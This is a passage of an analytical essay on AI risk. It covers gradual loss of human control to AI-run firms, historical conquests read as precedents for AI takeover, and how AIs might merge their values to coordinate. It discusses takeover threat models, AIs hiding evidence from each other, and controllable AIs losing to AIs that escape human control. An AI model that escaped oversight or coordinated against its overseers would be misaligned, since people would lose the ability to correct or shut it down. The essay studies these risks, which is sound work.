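Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection. A firm run by an AI that was aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition forces the firm to produce, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds, and an aligned AI would give them to the owners. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. It would also have told the board what was likely to happen. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story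 must be badly misaligned, and that solving alignment for individual systems would largely prevent this outcome.

Critch replied that the boards would give up control a little at a time. At first the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to act without checking. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they reach no agreement. Critch also thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. If a system preserved 99.99% of what its owners wanted at each step, and the losses multiplied, almost nothing would be left after a million steps.

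To Christiano, a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. So the two partly disagree about what to call the problem. But it also matters how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team could check one in a few days, the boards would have a collective action problem that a rule for all firms could solve. If checking becomes much harder as the systems become more capable, such a rule would help little until researchers solved the technical problem.

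A firm that maximises its share price may still fail to serve its shareholders' interests. Another participant in the discussion imagined owning part of a company that raises its share price by poisoning the place where its owners live. An AI told to maximise the share price could do the same without any technical fault, though an AI aligned with the owners themselves would not.

Shulman argued that governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China account for about two fifths of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than the threat of human extinction. Shulman added that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. But Shulman granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch put the chance of extinction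 this century through a gradual loss of control by two or more competing cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

If AI systems really are aligned with people, Christiano and Shulman seem to have the stronger argument. Critch's story requires owners and governments to keep giving up control after their own advisers have told them what will happen. The race model in which safety takes time shows that people do sometimes behave like that, but each team in that model has a chance of winning, whereas no human does in the late stages of the production web.

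### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose influence without any AI system disobeying its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this possibility with a sudden AI takeover. Their argument, which they set out at greater length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
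2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, people will lose both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
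5. The systems affect each other. Wealth can buy political influence, for example, which can then bring more wealth.
6. If they all drift together, humans may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

The second and most original claim is that a government that could tax AI companies and rely on automated weapons would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if elections continued. A government that needs taxes and soldiers has to keep enough of its people willing to work and fight. Nobody has seen a modern state that didn't need its people, so it is hard to know how much of their political influence comes from being needed. Some states that live on oil revenue are a partial guide, and many of them give their citizens money but little say in government.

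The change could begin long before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people working alone will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams are more productive, and their work expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, a growing share of economic and cultural work will move away from human values while humans still do part of it.

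Critics have attacked several steps of the argument, and some dispute that present institutions serve people well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. But the argument requires only that ordinary people have some influence now that they could lose, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that institutions are just. People with little political influence may depend even more on being needed as workers.

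Another common reply is that people could own shares in the AI economy, or that governments could tax AI companies and distribute the money. Either would keep people comfortable for as long as it lasted, but both depend on governments continuing to protect the property and benefits of people whose work they no longer need. An index fund also covers only the firms in its index, which might not include the most valuable ones in a rapidly changing economy.

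A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. A defender of the paper's view imagines asking such a system for help. The system agrees that humans are losing power and that only a massive reform of government could stop this. But the government's AI systems supervise it, so it can't advise anyone on how to force through the reform, and it offers mental health advice instead. The exchange is a joke, but a corrigible AI may indeed take correction from a company or a state rather than from the people who are losing influence.

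*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts such scenarios at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might handle difficult problems better and so increase people's effective control over their situation. This seems right for decisions that people can take back. It is less reassuring if they hand over control to avoid falling behind, because taking it back would then put them at a disadvantage. The same pressure could also make it hard to deal with problems as they emerge, as the essay suggests people could do.

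*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. A war or an economic collapse could interrupt it, although people might be worse off in other ways. Competition between states also may not have to harm their citizens. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to show that it can preserve their welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The world has nearly two hundred states, but only a few lead in AI.

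### Does whatever competes best crowd out the rest?

Many practices survive today despite being a competitive disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and they could have more energy if they restricted it less. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive arrangements.

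One explanation is that people who live far above subsistence, like the rats when food was plentiful, can spend resources on things that don't help them compete. Assadi warns that this may be temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, economic growth must eventually stop, and population may then catch up. If income were 30 times what people need to survive, total output stayed fixed, and the population grew by 1% a year, the surplus would last about 340 years. Human populations might not grow like this, since birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. But digital minds could copy themselves, and if their number doubled every year, the same surplus would last only about five years.

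Rapid technological change also protects practices that would otherwise lose. If 1% of firms adopted a practice that made them grow 1% a year faster than the rest, they would take about 460 years to make up half of the total. If new technology changes which practices work best every few decades, selection never has time to finish. Assadi concludes that the recent past is a poor guide to a future in which technology has slowed down or stopped. Selection could also speed up, because firms can copy a successful rival before it replaces them, and software can be copied even faster.

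The size of the disadvantage also matters. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) summarises a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that separates several disadvantages of having good values. Making AI safe may take time and money. Good values may also be a disadvantage in themselves, because they rule out some effective actions. Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with "locust-like" values, which cares only about growing and consuming resources.

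Suppose that a decent society and a locust-like one start out equal, and that decency makes the first society shrink by 1% relative to the second in each round of competition. The decent society still has 47% of their combined total after 10 rounds and 27% after 100, but only about 0.004% after 1,000. Even a very small disadvantage therefore leaves the decent society with almost nothing if competition goes on long enough, though it hardly matters if competition ends soon.

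The anonymous essay *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* takes the premise to an extreme, arguing that competition works against spending even on survival. In its example, a monster will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend an affordable amount to stop it. It predicts that humanity would almost certainly fail, because leaders who paid would lose ground to leaders who didn't. The essay allows that competition can produce defenses against dangers that are frequent and usually survivable, as it did with animals' immune systems.

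The prediction is too confident. Governments paid to protect the ozone layer even though much of the benefit was decades away, and the countries that paid didn't fall behind other countries as a result. A cost that is small compared with the existing gaps between competitors is unlikely to decide who wins within 200 years. The essay is more persuasive about dangers that are expensive to prevent and recur for thousands of years.

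Competition can also favour things that people value. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, asks how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. Human evolution was competitive, and it produced affection, fairness and a willingness to cooperate. But these traits developed mostly among people who had roughly similar power and something to gain from each other. Competing AIs might develop similar traits among themselves without extending them to humans.

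Finally, agents can compete now and pursue their values later. Shulman argued in 2012 that colonists who wanted to fill the universe with happiness could expand almost as fast as those who wanted only to expand. They would put everything into ships until there was nowhere left to go, and only then use their resources to create happiness. In the example above, the decent society would give up nothing during the race and finish with half.

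This works only if the race ends and leaves the agents safe enough to stop competing, which again requires a strong defensive advantage or an agreement. They must also be willing to wait and still have the same values at the end. Human societies would find this difficult, because people die and their successors often disagree with them. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could manage it better, since they need not age, could use error correction to preserve a detailed record of their values, and might be able to restore an earlier version of themselves if their values drifted.

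## What history shows about divided and united competitors

Farmers took thousands of years to displace foragers, but some conquests have taken only two or three years. Between 1519 and 1521, a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. One explanation is that the invaders acted together and the locals didn't. If this explanation holds in general, the losers of such wars should have had internal quarrels that the winners could exploit, similar invaders should have failed where there were none, and divided groups should rarely have beaten united ones.

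### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The Aztecs ruled mostly by collecting tribute, so many of the peoples under them kept their own rulers and armies, and their grievances remained. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded, fought the Spaniards briefly and then joined them.

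Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for several months. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses and fled to Tlaxcala. Spanish chroniclers report that Aztec envoys then offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance if they would turn on the Spaniards. One Tlaxcalan general wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. After decades of war, they had little reason to trust an Aztec promise. This commitment problem probably saved Cortés, whose surviving men were exhausted and had lost their cannons.

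When the final assault began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats. He also had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so only about one in a hundred of his soldiers was Spanish. The Aztecs had 400 boats and between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

From Tlaxcala's point of view, this was a war between Mexican states in which one side had Spanish help. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall criticises accounts that treat the native allies as minor participants or the conquest as complete by 1521. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, who had reason to exaggerate their own part. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented an exploitative campaign as a just war.

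The Tlaxcalans got rid of an enemy that had threatened them for generations, so their choice made sense at the time. But their help made Cortés stronger, and more Spaniards kept arriving. Spain later broke its treaties with its allies, who by then could not enforce them.

### The East India Company

In India the invader was a trading company, the East India Company. Robert Clive sailed to Bengal in 1756 to recover its base at Calcutta, which the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, had captured. After retaking it, Clive conspired with Siraj's commander, Mir Jafar, and with a family of bankers who wanted a different ruler. At the Battle of Plassey in June 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers, most of them Indian, faced a Bengal army of roughly 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded a large part of that army and kept their troops out of the fighting. The Company lost about twenty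 men. Mir Jafar became ruler, the Company received £2.5 million, and Clive received £234,000.

Seven years later, at Buxar, the Company's army of about 7,000 beat perhaps 40,000 men brought by an alliance of the ruler of Awadh, a deposed ruler of Bengal and the Mughal emperor. The allies coordinated badly, but the battle is also evidence that drilled infantry could beat a much larger army. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more Indian soldiers.

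The Company came closest to defeat in southern and western India in 1780, when Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas joined forces against it. That September, Mysore's army destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur. The Company then made separate terms with Hyderabad and, in 1782, with the Marathas, which left Mysore to fight alone. In the next war, from 1790 to 1792, Hyderabad and the Marathas fought on the Company's side and took a share of Mysore's territory. The Company attacked the Marathas in 1803, and Holkar, one of their most powerful chiefs, stayed out of the war until the other chiefs had lost.

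Each of these rulers had reason to fear his neighbours, and helping the Company against them brought a quick reward. An alliance against the Company protected even rulers who contributed little, and any member could leave it for a better offer. The rulers of southern India were in much the same position as the three businesses whose coalitions never settled, except that an outsider was making the offers.

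### Division, disease, weapons and experience

Kokotajlo compares Cortés with two other conquerors of the same period. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, when Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war over the throne. Pizarro ambushed the new emperor and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured some of the most important trading ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

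| Conquest | Local division | Epidemics | Weapons and ships | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Tlaxcala and others supplied most of the army | Smallpox arrived in 1520 | Steel, horses, guns, boats | Conquest of the Caribbean islands |
| Peru | Civil war, then puppet rulers | Smallpox killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived | Steel, horses, guns | Cortés's example |
| Indian Ocean ports | Local allies in many campaigns | Not a factor | Better ships, but enemies sometimes had more cannons | A century of forts and raids along the African coast |
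| India | Defectors and rival states | Not a factor in the Company's favour | Drilled infantry, field guns, a navy | Wars against the French |

Kokotajlo attributes the conquests mainly to technology and to what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks the conquerors gained from experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that steel armour had mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that order only a 20% chance of being right. Some readers think he underrates the technology. European infantry took centuries to learn how to withstand a cavalry charge, and the Aztecs and Incas had only a few years.

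Matthew Barnett objected that disease explains the American cases better than weapons or cunning. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90% or more of the native population of the Americas. Although many African societies had no better weapons than the Aztecs, Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them against malaria.

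Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards would still have been far outnumbered. If disease kills nine tenths of the people in a region 10,000 times the invader's size, an invader who conquers it has still beaten a region 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society in which nine people in ten have died has much less than a tenth of its former strength, because nobody knows who is in command. Another participant suggested that the disagreement was about whether the loss of power was nearer 90% or 99.9%.

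The timing supports Kokotajlo's account in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. Smallpox reached Mexico a year after Cortés, who by then held the emperor captive and had Tlaxcala as an ally. It killed the next emperor and many warriors before the siege of Tenochtitlan, but the population took most of a century and several epidemics to fall by nine tenths. In Peru the disease arrived before the conquest and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two surviving sons then fought over the throne. Disease therefore caused much of the division that Pizarro exploited.

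For this reason nobody can divide the credit into percentages that add up to a hundred. If Pizarro needed both a civil war and a surprise attack with horses, removing either would have saved the Incas, so each accounts for the whole result. Comparing cases is more useful. The Portuguese and the East India Company succeeded without help from epidemics, so a small force doesn't always need an epidemic to win, but all four conquerors had local allies and some military advantage.

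But Kokotajlo chose conquerors who won. He argues that this isn't cherry-picking because they came from one small region in one short period, and because he sees few failures alongside them. There were several failures, though. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four survived. In 1513, Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guarded the Red Sea. Barnett also doubted that capturing ports was comparable to conquering a civilisation. After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew an earlier concession that such conquests might require chaos and disruption. He said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

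The cases indicate that without local division, none of these conquests would have been likely at the speed and with the numbers involved. But division was far from sufficient, since Mexico had been full of quarrelling states for centuries before outsiders arrived with the means to exploit their divisions.

### War and the growth of large societies

Peter Turchin studies history with mathematical models. His main idea is that war between societies favours those whose members cooperate on a large scale. To try to avoid choosing only conquests that suit an argument, he has tested theories on thousands of years of data from many regions.

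*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. It divided the land into squares 100 kilometres across, and each farming square began as an independent society. A society could acquire institutions that help millions of people cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but these took resources to maintain and were much easier to lose than to gain. Neighbouring societies fought each other, and larger ones with more of these institutions won more often. The losers sometimes adopted the winners' institutions. The spread of military technology from the grasslands of central Eurasia, where people first rode horses, made this more likely, while mountains made it less likely.

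The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states existed, which is impressive for a model with 12 parameters and 7,941 points to predict. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%. The model assumes that cooperative institutions win wars, so a good fit can't prove that they do. Horses might have produced large states simply by carrying armies further.

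In a later study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues examined 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Using the Seshat databank, which records more than 100 features of past societies, they measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They then compared more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, religion and war, to find which causes in one century best predicted these measures in the next.

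Only agriculture and war consistently predicted growth on all three measures. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. The best model for size was

next century's size = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C,

where *S* is the present size, *A* is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming became common, and *C* rises from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive together. Size is on a logarithmic scale, where 6 corresponds to a population of about a million and each extra point means ten times as many people. The arrival of iron and cavalry adds 0.32, which roughly doubles a society's expected size a century later.

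The effect builds up because each century starts from where the last one ended. If a society harvests one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years, and those figures are held fixed, the equation predicts that it would settle at about 36,000 people without iron and cavalry. With them, it would reach about 330,000 after four centuries and eventually settle at a million. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but the pace fits the record. In the main regions of Eurasia, the first very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

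The study gives only indirect support to the claim that united groups beat divided ones. It measures how large and organised societies were, but people in a large empire can still hate each other. It also uses military technology as a proxy for the intensity of war, although better weapons can help a ruler expand without making the ruler's people more united. Turchin and colleagues mention that Kamehameha I, who ruled part of Hawaii, conquered the rest soon after Western weapons became available. His rivals were divided, but they had been divided before without any one ruler controlling all the islands.

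The Incas are an awkward exception because they built a vast empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies. Walter Scheidel, a historian who admires this kind of research, replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026) that llamas do little to explain an empire of such size and variety.

Critics have also found problems with how Seshat researchers turn history into data. Most of the criticism concerned an earlier Seshat study on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large societies. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61% of the study's data points on such gods were missing values, mostly from smaller societies. The study had treated these unknown cases as if people there had no such belief. The team retracted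 it, although the corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that the main findings hardly changed. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), a group of historians and archaeologists objected to how the team had coded its sources.

The 2022 study of war filled in missing values repeatedly with plausible estimates, so it doesn't have this error. A more serious worry is that a variable that predicts the next century's growth may only accompany the real cause. For example, trade, ideas and administrators may have travelled along the same routes as horses. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, criticised every step of a related study on religion, including its modelling. Turchin answered that they knew only one approach to causation, which relies on causal diagrams.

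Two essays in a 2026 issue of the journal Cliodynamics raise further doubts. Gary Feinman argues that Seshat's measures of government and inequality may hide important differences between societies. The economist Oded Galor suggests that conflict strengthened cooperation only where people already had some habit of cooperating, and deepened divisions elsewhere. Bengal in 1757 fits Galor's account better than Turchin's, because the threat of war gave Mir Jafar a chance to change sides.

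### Cells, colonies and states

Biology offers a longer record of independent units combining into larger ones. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe several cases in which organisms that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. The mitochondria that supply energy to human cells descend from free-living bacteria. Animals and plants descend from single cells, and insect colonies with sterile workers descend from solitary insects. *Peter Turchin's new book*, from the Complexity Science Hub, also applies the term "major transition" to the rise of large human societies over the past 10,000 years.

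These transitions lasted because the larger units limited competition among their parts. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from a single fertilised egg, so they share the same genes and have little to gain by outbreeding one another. Cancer develops when some cells do so anyway. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, which leaves reproduction to the queen.

But the organisms that stayed independent survived. Bacteria still outweigh all animals by about 35 to 1. They reproduce quickly and live in places where an animal would starve. A larger unit may win where size helps without competing elsewhere. States are also much looser than bodies. Their citizens pursue their own interests and have their own children, and provinces, unlike organs, can break away and do well.

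### Divided defenders who won

In 480 BCE the Persian king Xerxes, whose empire stretched from Egypt to the borders of India, invaded a Greece of several hundred independent cities. The Greeks won, though the monument they set up at Delphi names only about thirty cities. Argos stayed neutral, and Thebes fought for the Persians. Athens supplied about half the fleet at the decisive Battle of Salamis but let a Spartan command it, because other allies refused to serve under an Athenian. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, the Athenian general Themistocles kept the fleet together partly by threatening to take every Athenian ship to Italy.

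A small share of the divided Greek city-states defeated the centralised Persian Empire by cooperating just enough to fight two campaigns, one at sea and one on land. Within a few decades Athens and Sparta were at war, and Persia eventually paid for the Spartan fleet that defeated Athens. In 386 BCE the Persian king dictated the terms of a general peace among the Greeks, so Persia had achieved more by paying Greeks to fight each other than by invading them.

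Division can also help defenders directly. Pizarro paralysed the Inca state by capturing its emperor, but the Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture, and their many local leaders made war and peace independently. In an uprising that began in 1598, they forced the Spaniards to abandon seven towns, and they stayed independent until the 1880s. The Spaniards conquered the two most centralised states in the Americas faster than they conquered many peoples without a central government.

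Modern guerrillas have beaten much stronger states. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examined conflicts in which one side had at least five times the power of the other. The weaker side won about 12% of those between 1800 and 1849, and 55% of those between 1950 and 1998. It did much better when it avoided the kind of fighting the stronger side had prepared for.

A weak side can still be united. The Vietnamese communists who outlasted the United States had a disciplined party and a single aim, whereas Americans disagreed bitterly about the war. Afghanistan in the 1980s is a better test of whether a divided side can win. Seven main parties, along with many local commanders who obeyed none of them, fought the Soviet army until it withdrew in 1989. They had foreign weapons and money. They never agreed on who should rule, and after the Soviet-backed government fell in 1992,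 they fought each other for Kabul.

The Afghan resistance groups could succeed while divided because every ambush added to the occupier's losses, whether or not anyone else attacked that day. Taking and governing Kabul, however, required many groups to act together, as in a stag hunt. Division is therefore less of a disadvantage when a group's members can make progress separately, as they often can in resisting an occupier, than when success depends on most of them joining in at once.

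### Europe's division

Europe is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that divided agents lose to united ones, because it spent more than a thousand years divided and then dominated most of the world. Hume argued in 1742 that learning benefits from having several independent states near one another. Scheidel gives the fullest modern version of this argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). The Roman Empire at its height ruled about four fifths of Europe's people, and no later state has held anything like that share for long. Scheidel argues that this failure to rebuild the empire made modern economic growth possible, because rulers had to compete and nobody could impose a bad policy on the whole continent.

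The usual example is Columbus, who took his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. China had sent huge fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, but when the imperial court lost interest, Chinese captains had no rival court to turn to. People with unwelcome ideas could also move. Descartes did much of his work in the Dutch Republic, and Voltaire bought a house near the Swiss border so he could leave France quickly.

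Competition also made Europeans better at war. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), describes European rulers as contestants in a tournament who spent heavily on armies and navies for centuries and kept improving their guns and ships. Some of the experience that Kokotajlo credits to the conquerors came from wars between Europeans. By 1839 the Europeans' advantage was so large that Britain could attack China, a single empire of about 400 million people, and win with an expedition of no more than about 20,000 soldiers.

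There are good objections to treating division as the main cause. India was also divided, and its states competed just as fiercely. Song China (960–1279) used paper money, the magnetic compass and gunpowder weapons long before Europe did, though Scheidel's defenders can reply that this case is less clear because the Song faced powerful rival states to the north. Europe's competition also led to devastating wars. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps a fifth or more of the population of the German lands.

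Even if Scheidel is right, the benefits took centuries to arrive, and Europeans had to avoid conquest in the meantime. Geography helped, because Western Europe lies far from the grasslands that produced the most dangerous cavalry armies. Scheidel uses this distance to explain why no new empire formed there, much as Turchin's simulation would predict. But Europe's quarrels gave outsiders opportunities. In the 1530s the king of France allied with the Ottoman sultan against the Habsburgs, whose capital the sultan had recently besieged.

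Division can therefore be an advantage over centuries but a danger over a few years. Rival states will try more ideas than a single government would, and some of those ideas will make them stronger. But a state can lose a war before it benefits from those ideas, as the Indian states did.

### How united the winners were

Most of the winners were divided themselves. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the Aztec emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's family executed his partner, Diego de Almagro, and Almagro's supporters later murdered Pizarro. Albuquerque took the port of Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. In August 1780, three weeks before the Company's disastrous defeat at Pollilur, the head of its government in India, Warren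 Hastings, shot and wounded a member of his own council in a duel.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the conquerors' quarrels as the Spaniards exploited those of the Aztecs and Incas. His answer is that the conquerors were skilled at diplomacy and presumably "united in the ways that mattered". This is a little too convenient, since any winner must have been united enough to win. The explanation needs independent evidence of what they agreed on.

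A Spaniard who lost a quarrel with another Spaniard still wanted gold, land and a pardon from the king, and he was more likely to get them under another Spanish commander than from an Aztec or Inca ruler. The men sent to arrest Cortés could therefore join him within days. A Tlaxcalan who disliked the Aztecs could expect to gain more from their defeat than from their survival. The Spaniards disagreed about who should profit from the conquest, while the peoples of Mexico disagreed about whether to resist it. European states later divided up colonies by treaty in a similar way, while remaining rivals in Europe.

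Local rulers sometimes tried to use divisions among the Spaniards. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and held out in the mountains. He sheltered several of Almagro's supporters after they lost their war against the Crown. In 1544 they stabbed him to death, apparently hoping this would earn them a pardon.

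## How superintelligent agents might coordinate better than humans

Superintelligent agents might coordinate better than humans because they might be able to show each other their intentions and bind themselves to agreements. Pizarro and Almagro conquered Peru as partners, but neither could show the other what he intended or bind himself to share what they won, and they died as enemies. The Incas had the same problem. Nobody can copy a human brain, read it line by line or edit its goals, but programmers do such things to ordinary software every day. How much this would help depends on the obstacle to agreement. In Fearon's account, rational states fail to agree because of private information and commitment problems, and any group can also get stuck over how to divide a gain.

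### Merging two aims

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggests that artificial general intelligences (AIs able to do almost any mental work that humans can) might coordinate by merging their values. Two AIs with different utility functions would each adopt the same weighted sum of both, and each would check that the other had done so. Or they could build a successor that maximises the weighted sum and give it all their resources. Either method removes the commitment problem, because no remaining agent would gain by breaking the agreement.

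Suppose one AI wants telescopes and another wants gardens. A mountain has room for 10 telescopes or 4 gardens, and a valley has room for 2 telescopes or 10 gardens. The first AI owns the valley and the second owns the mountain, so they end up with 2 telescopes and 4 gardens. They could swap, but whoever handed over land first would have to trust the other to follow. If both adopt the aim of maximising the total number of telescopes and gardens, they will put 10 telescopes on the mountain and 10 gardens in the valley, and neither will want to undo this later.

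Rival royal families tried something similar when they married their children to each other, hoping that a shared heir would care about both houses. But an heir may favour one side, and parents usually hand over their property as late as they can, whereas two AIs could hand over theirs immediately.

Choosing the weights is harder because a utility function has no natural unit. If the gardener multiplied all its utilities by a thousand, it would make the same choices, but maximizing the simple sum of the two AIs' utilities would now put gardens everywhere. The AIs therefore need a common scale. They might set each one's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, which makes a telescope worth 1/12 and a garden 1/14. This scale leads to the same plan as before. So does any scale that values a garden at between a fifth of a telescope and two and a half telescopes, but a scale outside that range gives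 one AI everything.

They still have to bargain within it. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The plan above gains 8 telescopes and 6 gardens, for a product of 48, and no other plan or lottery has a larger one. AIs that had direct access to their own utility functions could use them in such a rule, which people can't do. But the rule also requires knowing what each side would get without a deal. If the gardener could convince the other side that its fallback was 8 gardens instead of 4, the rule would give it a 15% chance of taking both sites. Merging therefore solves the commitment problem but not the problem of private information.

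Dai thinks enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, infighting and red tape. Most of their staff could agree that this is wasteful, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

Even a fair weight can turn out badly for the gardener. If someone invents a telescope so small that fifty fit in the valley, the merged AI will fill the valley with telescopes and leave no gardens. The gardener might accept this risk in return for a larger weight, but it would have to estimate the risk before merging.

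Agents who disagree about the facts need something other than a fixed weighted sum, as Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Critch considers two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a domestic robot, who want one machine to act for both. Critch proved that an efficient policy, which leaves no free gains for either party, has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also has to shift weight over time towards whoever predicts better:

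new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to what the machine observed.

Suppose the astronomer thinks each year has an 80% chance of being dry, the gardener thinks 20%, and they start with equal weights. After one dry year, the gardener's weight is a quarter of the astronomer's, and after two it is a sixteenth. That is less than a fifth, so if the merged AI allocates the land then, it will build only telescopes. In effect, each party bet its influence over the merged AI on its own forecasts. The gardener agreed to this because it expected wet years, which would have moved the weights in its favor.

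Critch assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and has nothing more to learn from it. Two AIs that hid evidence from each other would not meet this condition, and either could accept a bet that the other already knew how to win. The terms of an agreement matter because parties who can't agree on a joint machine will probably build separate ones and race.

A more basic objection is that AIs may not have explicit utility functions. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, and whatever values they have are spread across billions of numbers. Two such AIs could instead have both networks score every option and add the scores, but a search for the highest total will tend to find options that one network has overrated. Dai expects AIs to eventually give themselves a stable, explicit statement of their values, partly because it would make them harder to manipulate.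 If so, AIs with simple aims, such as making paperclips, would find merging easier than AIs that try to respect everything people care about.

Merging could also put controllable AIs at a disadvantage. Suppose people can shut down or correct one AI, while another is under nobody's control. The independent AI has little reason to give up its independence for a share in a successor that people can switch off. The controllable AI can't help build a successor that people can't switch off without escaping their control. Dai infers that an AI that humans can shut down may be unable to merge with others, and may therefore lose to AIs that can. This inference assumes that merging is much better than other ways of cooperating. Controllable AIs that answer to the same people could still merge with each other, and they could trade with other AIs under contract, as companies do.

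### Copies that share an aim

Agents don't need to merge if they already have the same aim. *AGIs as collectives* argues that even a developer who trained only one AGI would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. Humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of humans learned from each other, not because any one human was clever enough to take over the world.

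Shulman calls self-sacrificing groups of copied brains "superorganisms". In a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, summarising the argument, attribute most of these groups' advantages to how easy it is to duplicate software and preserve individuals with useful traits.

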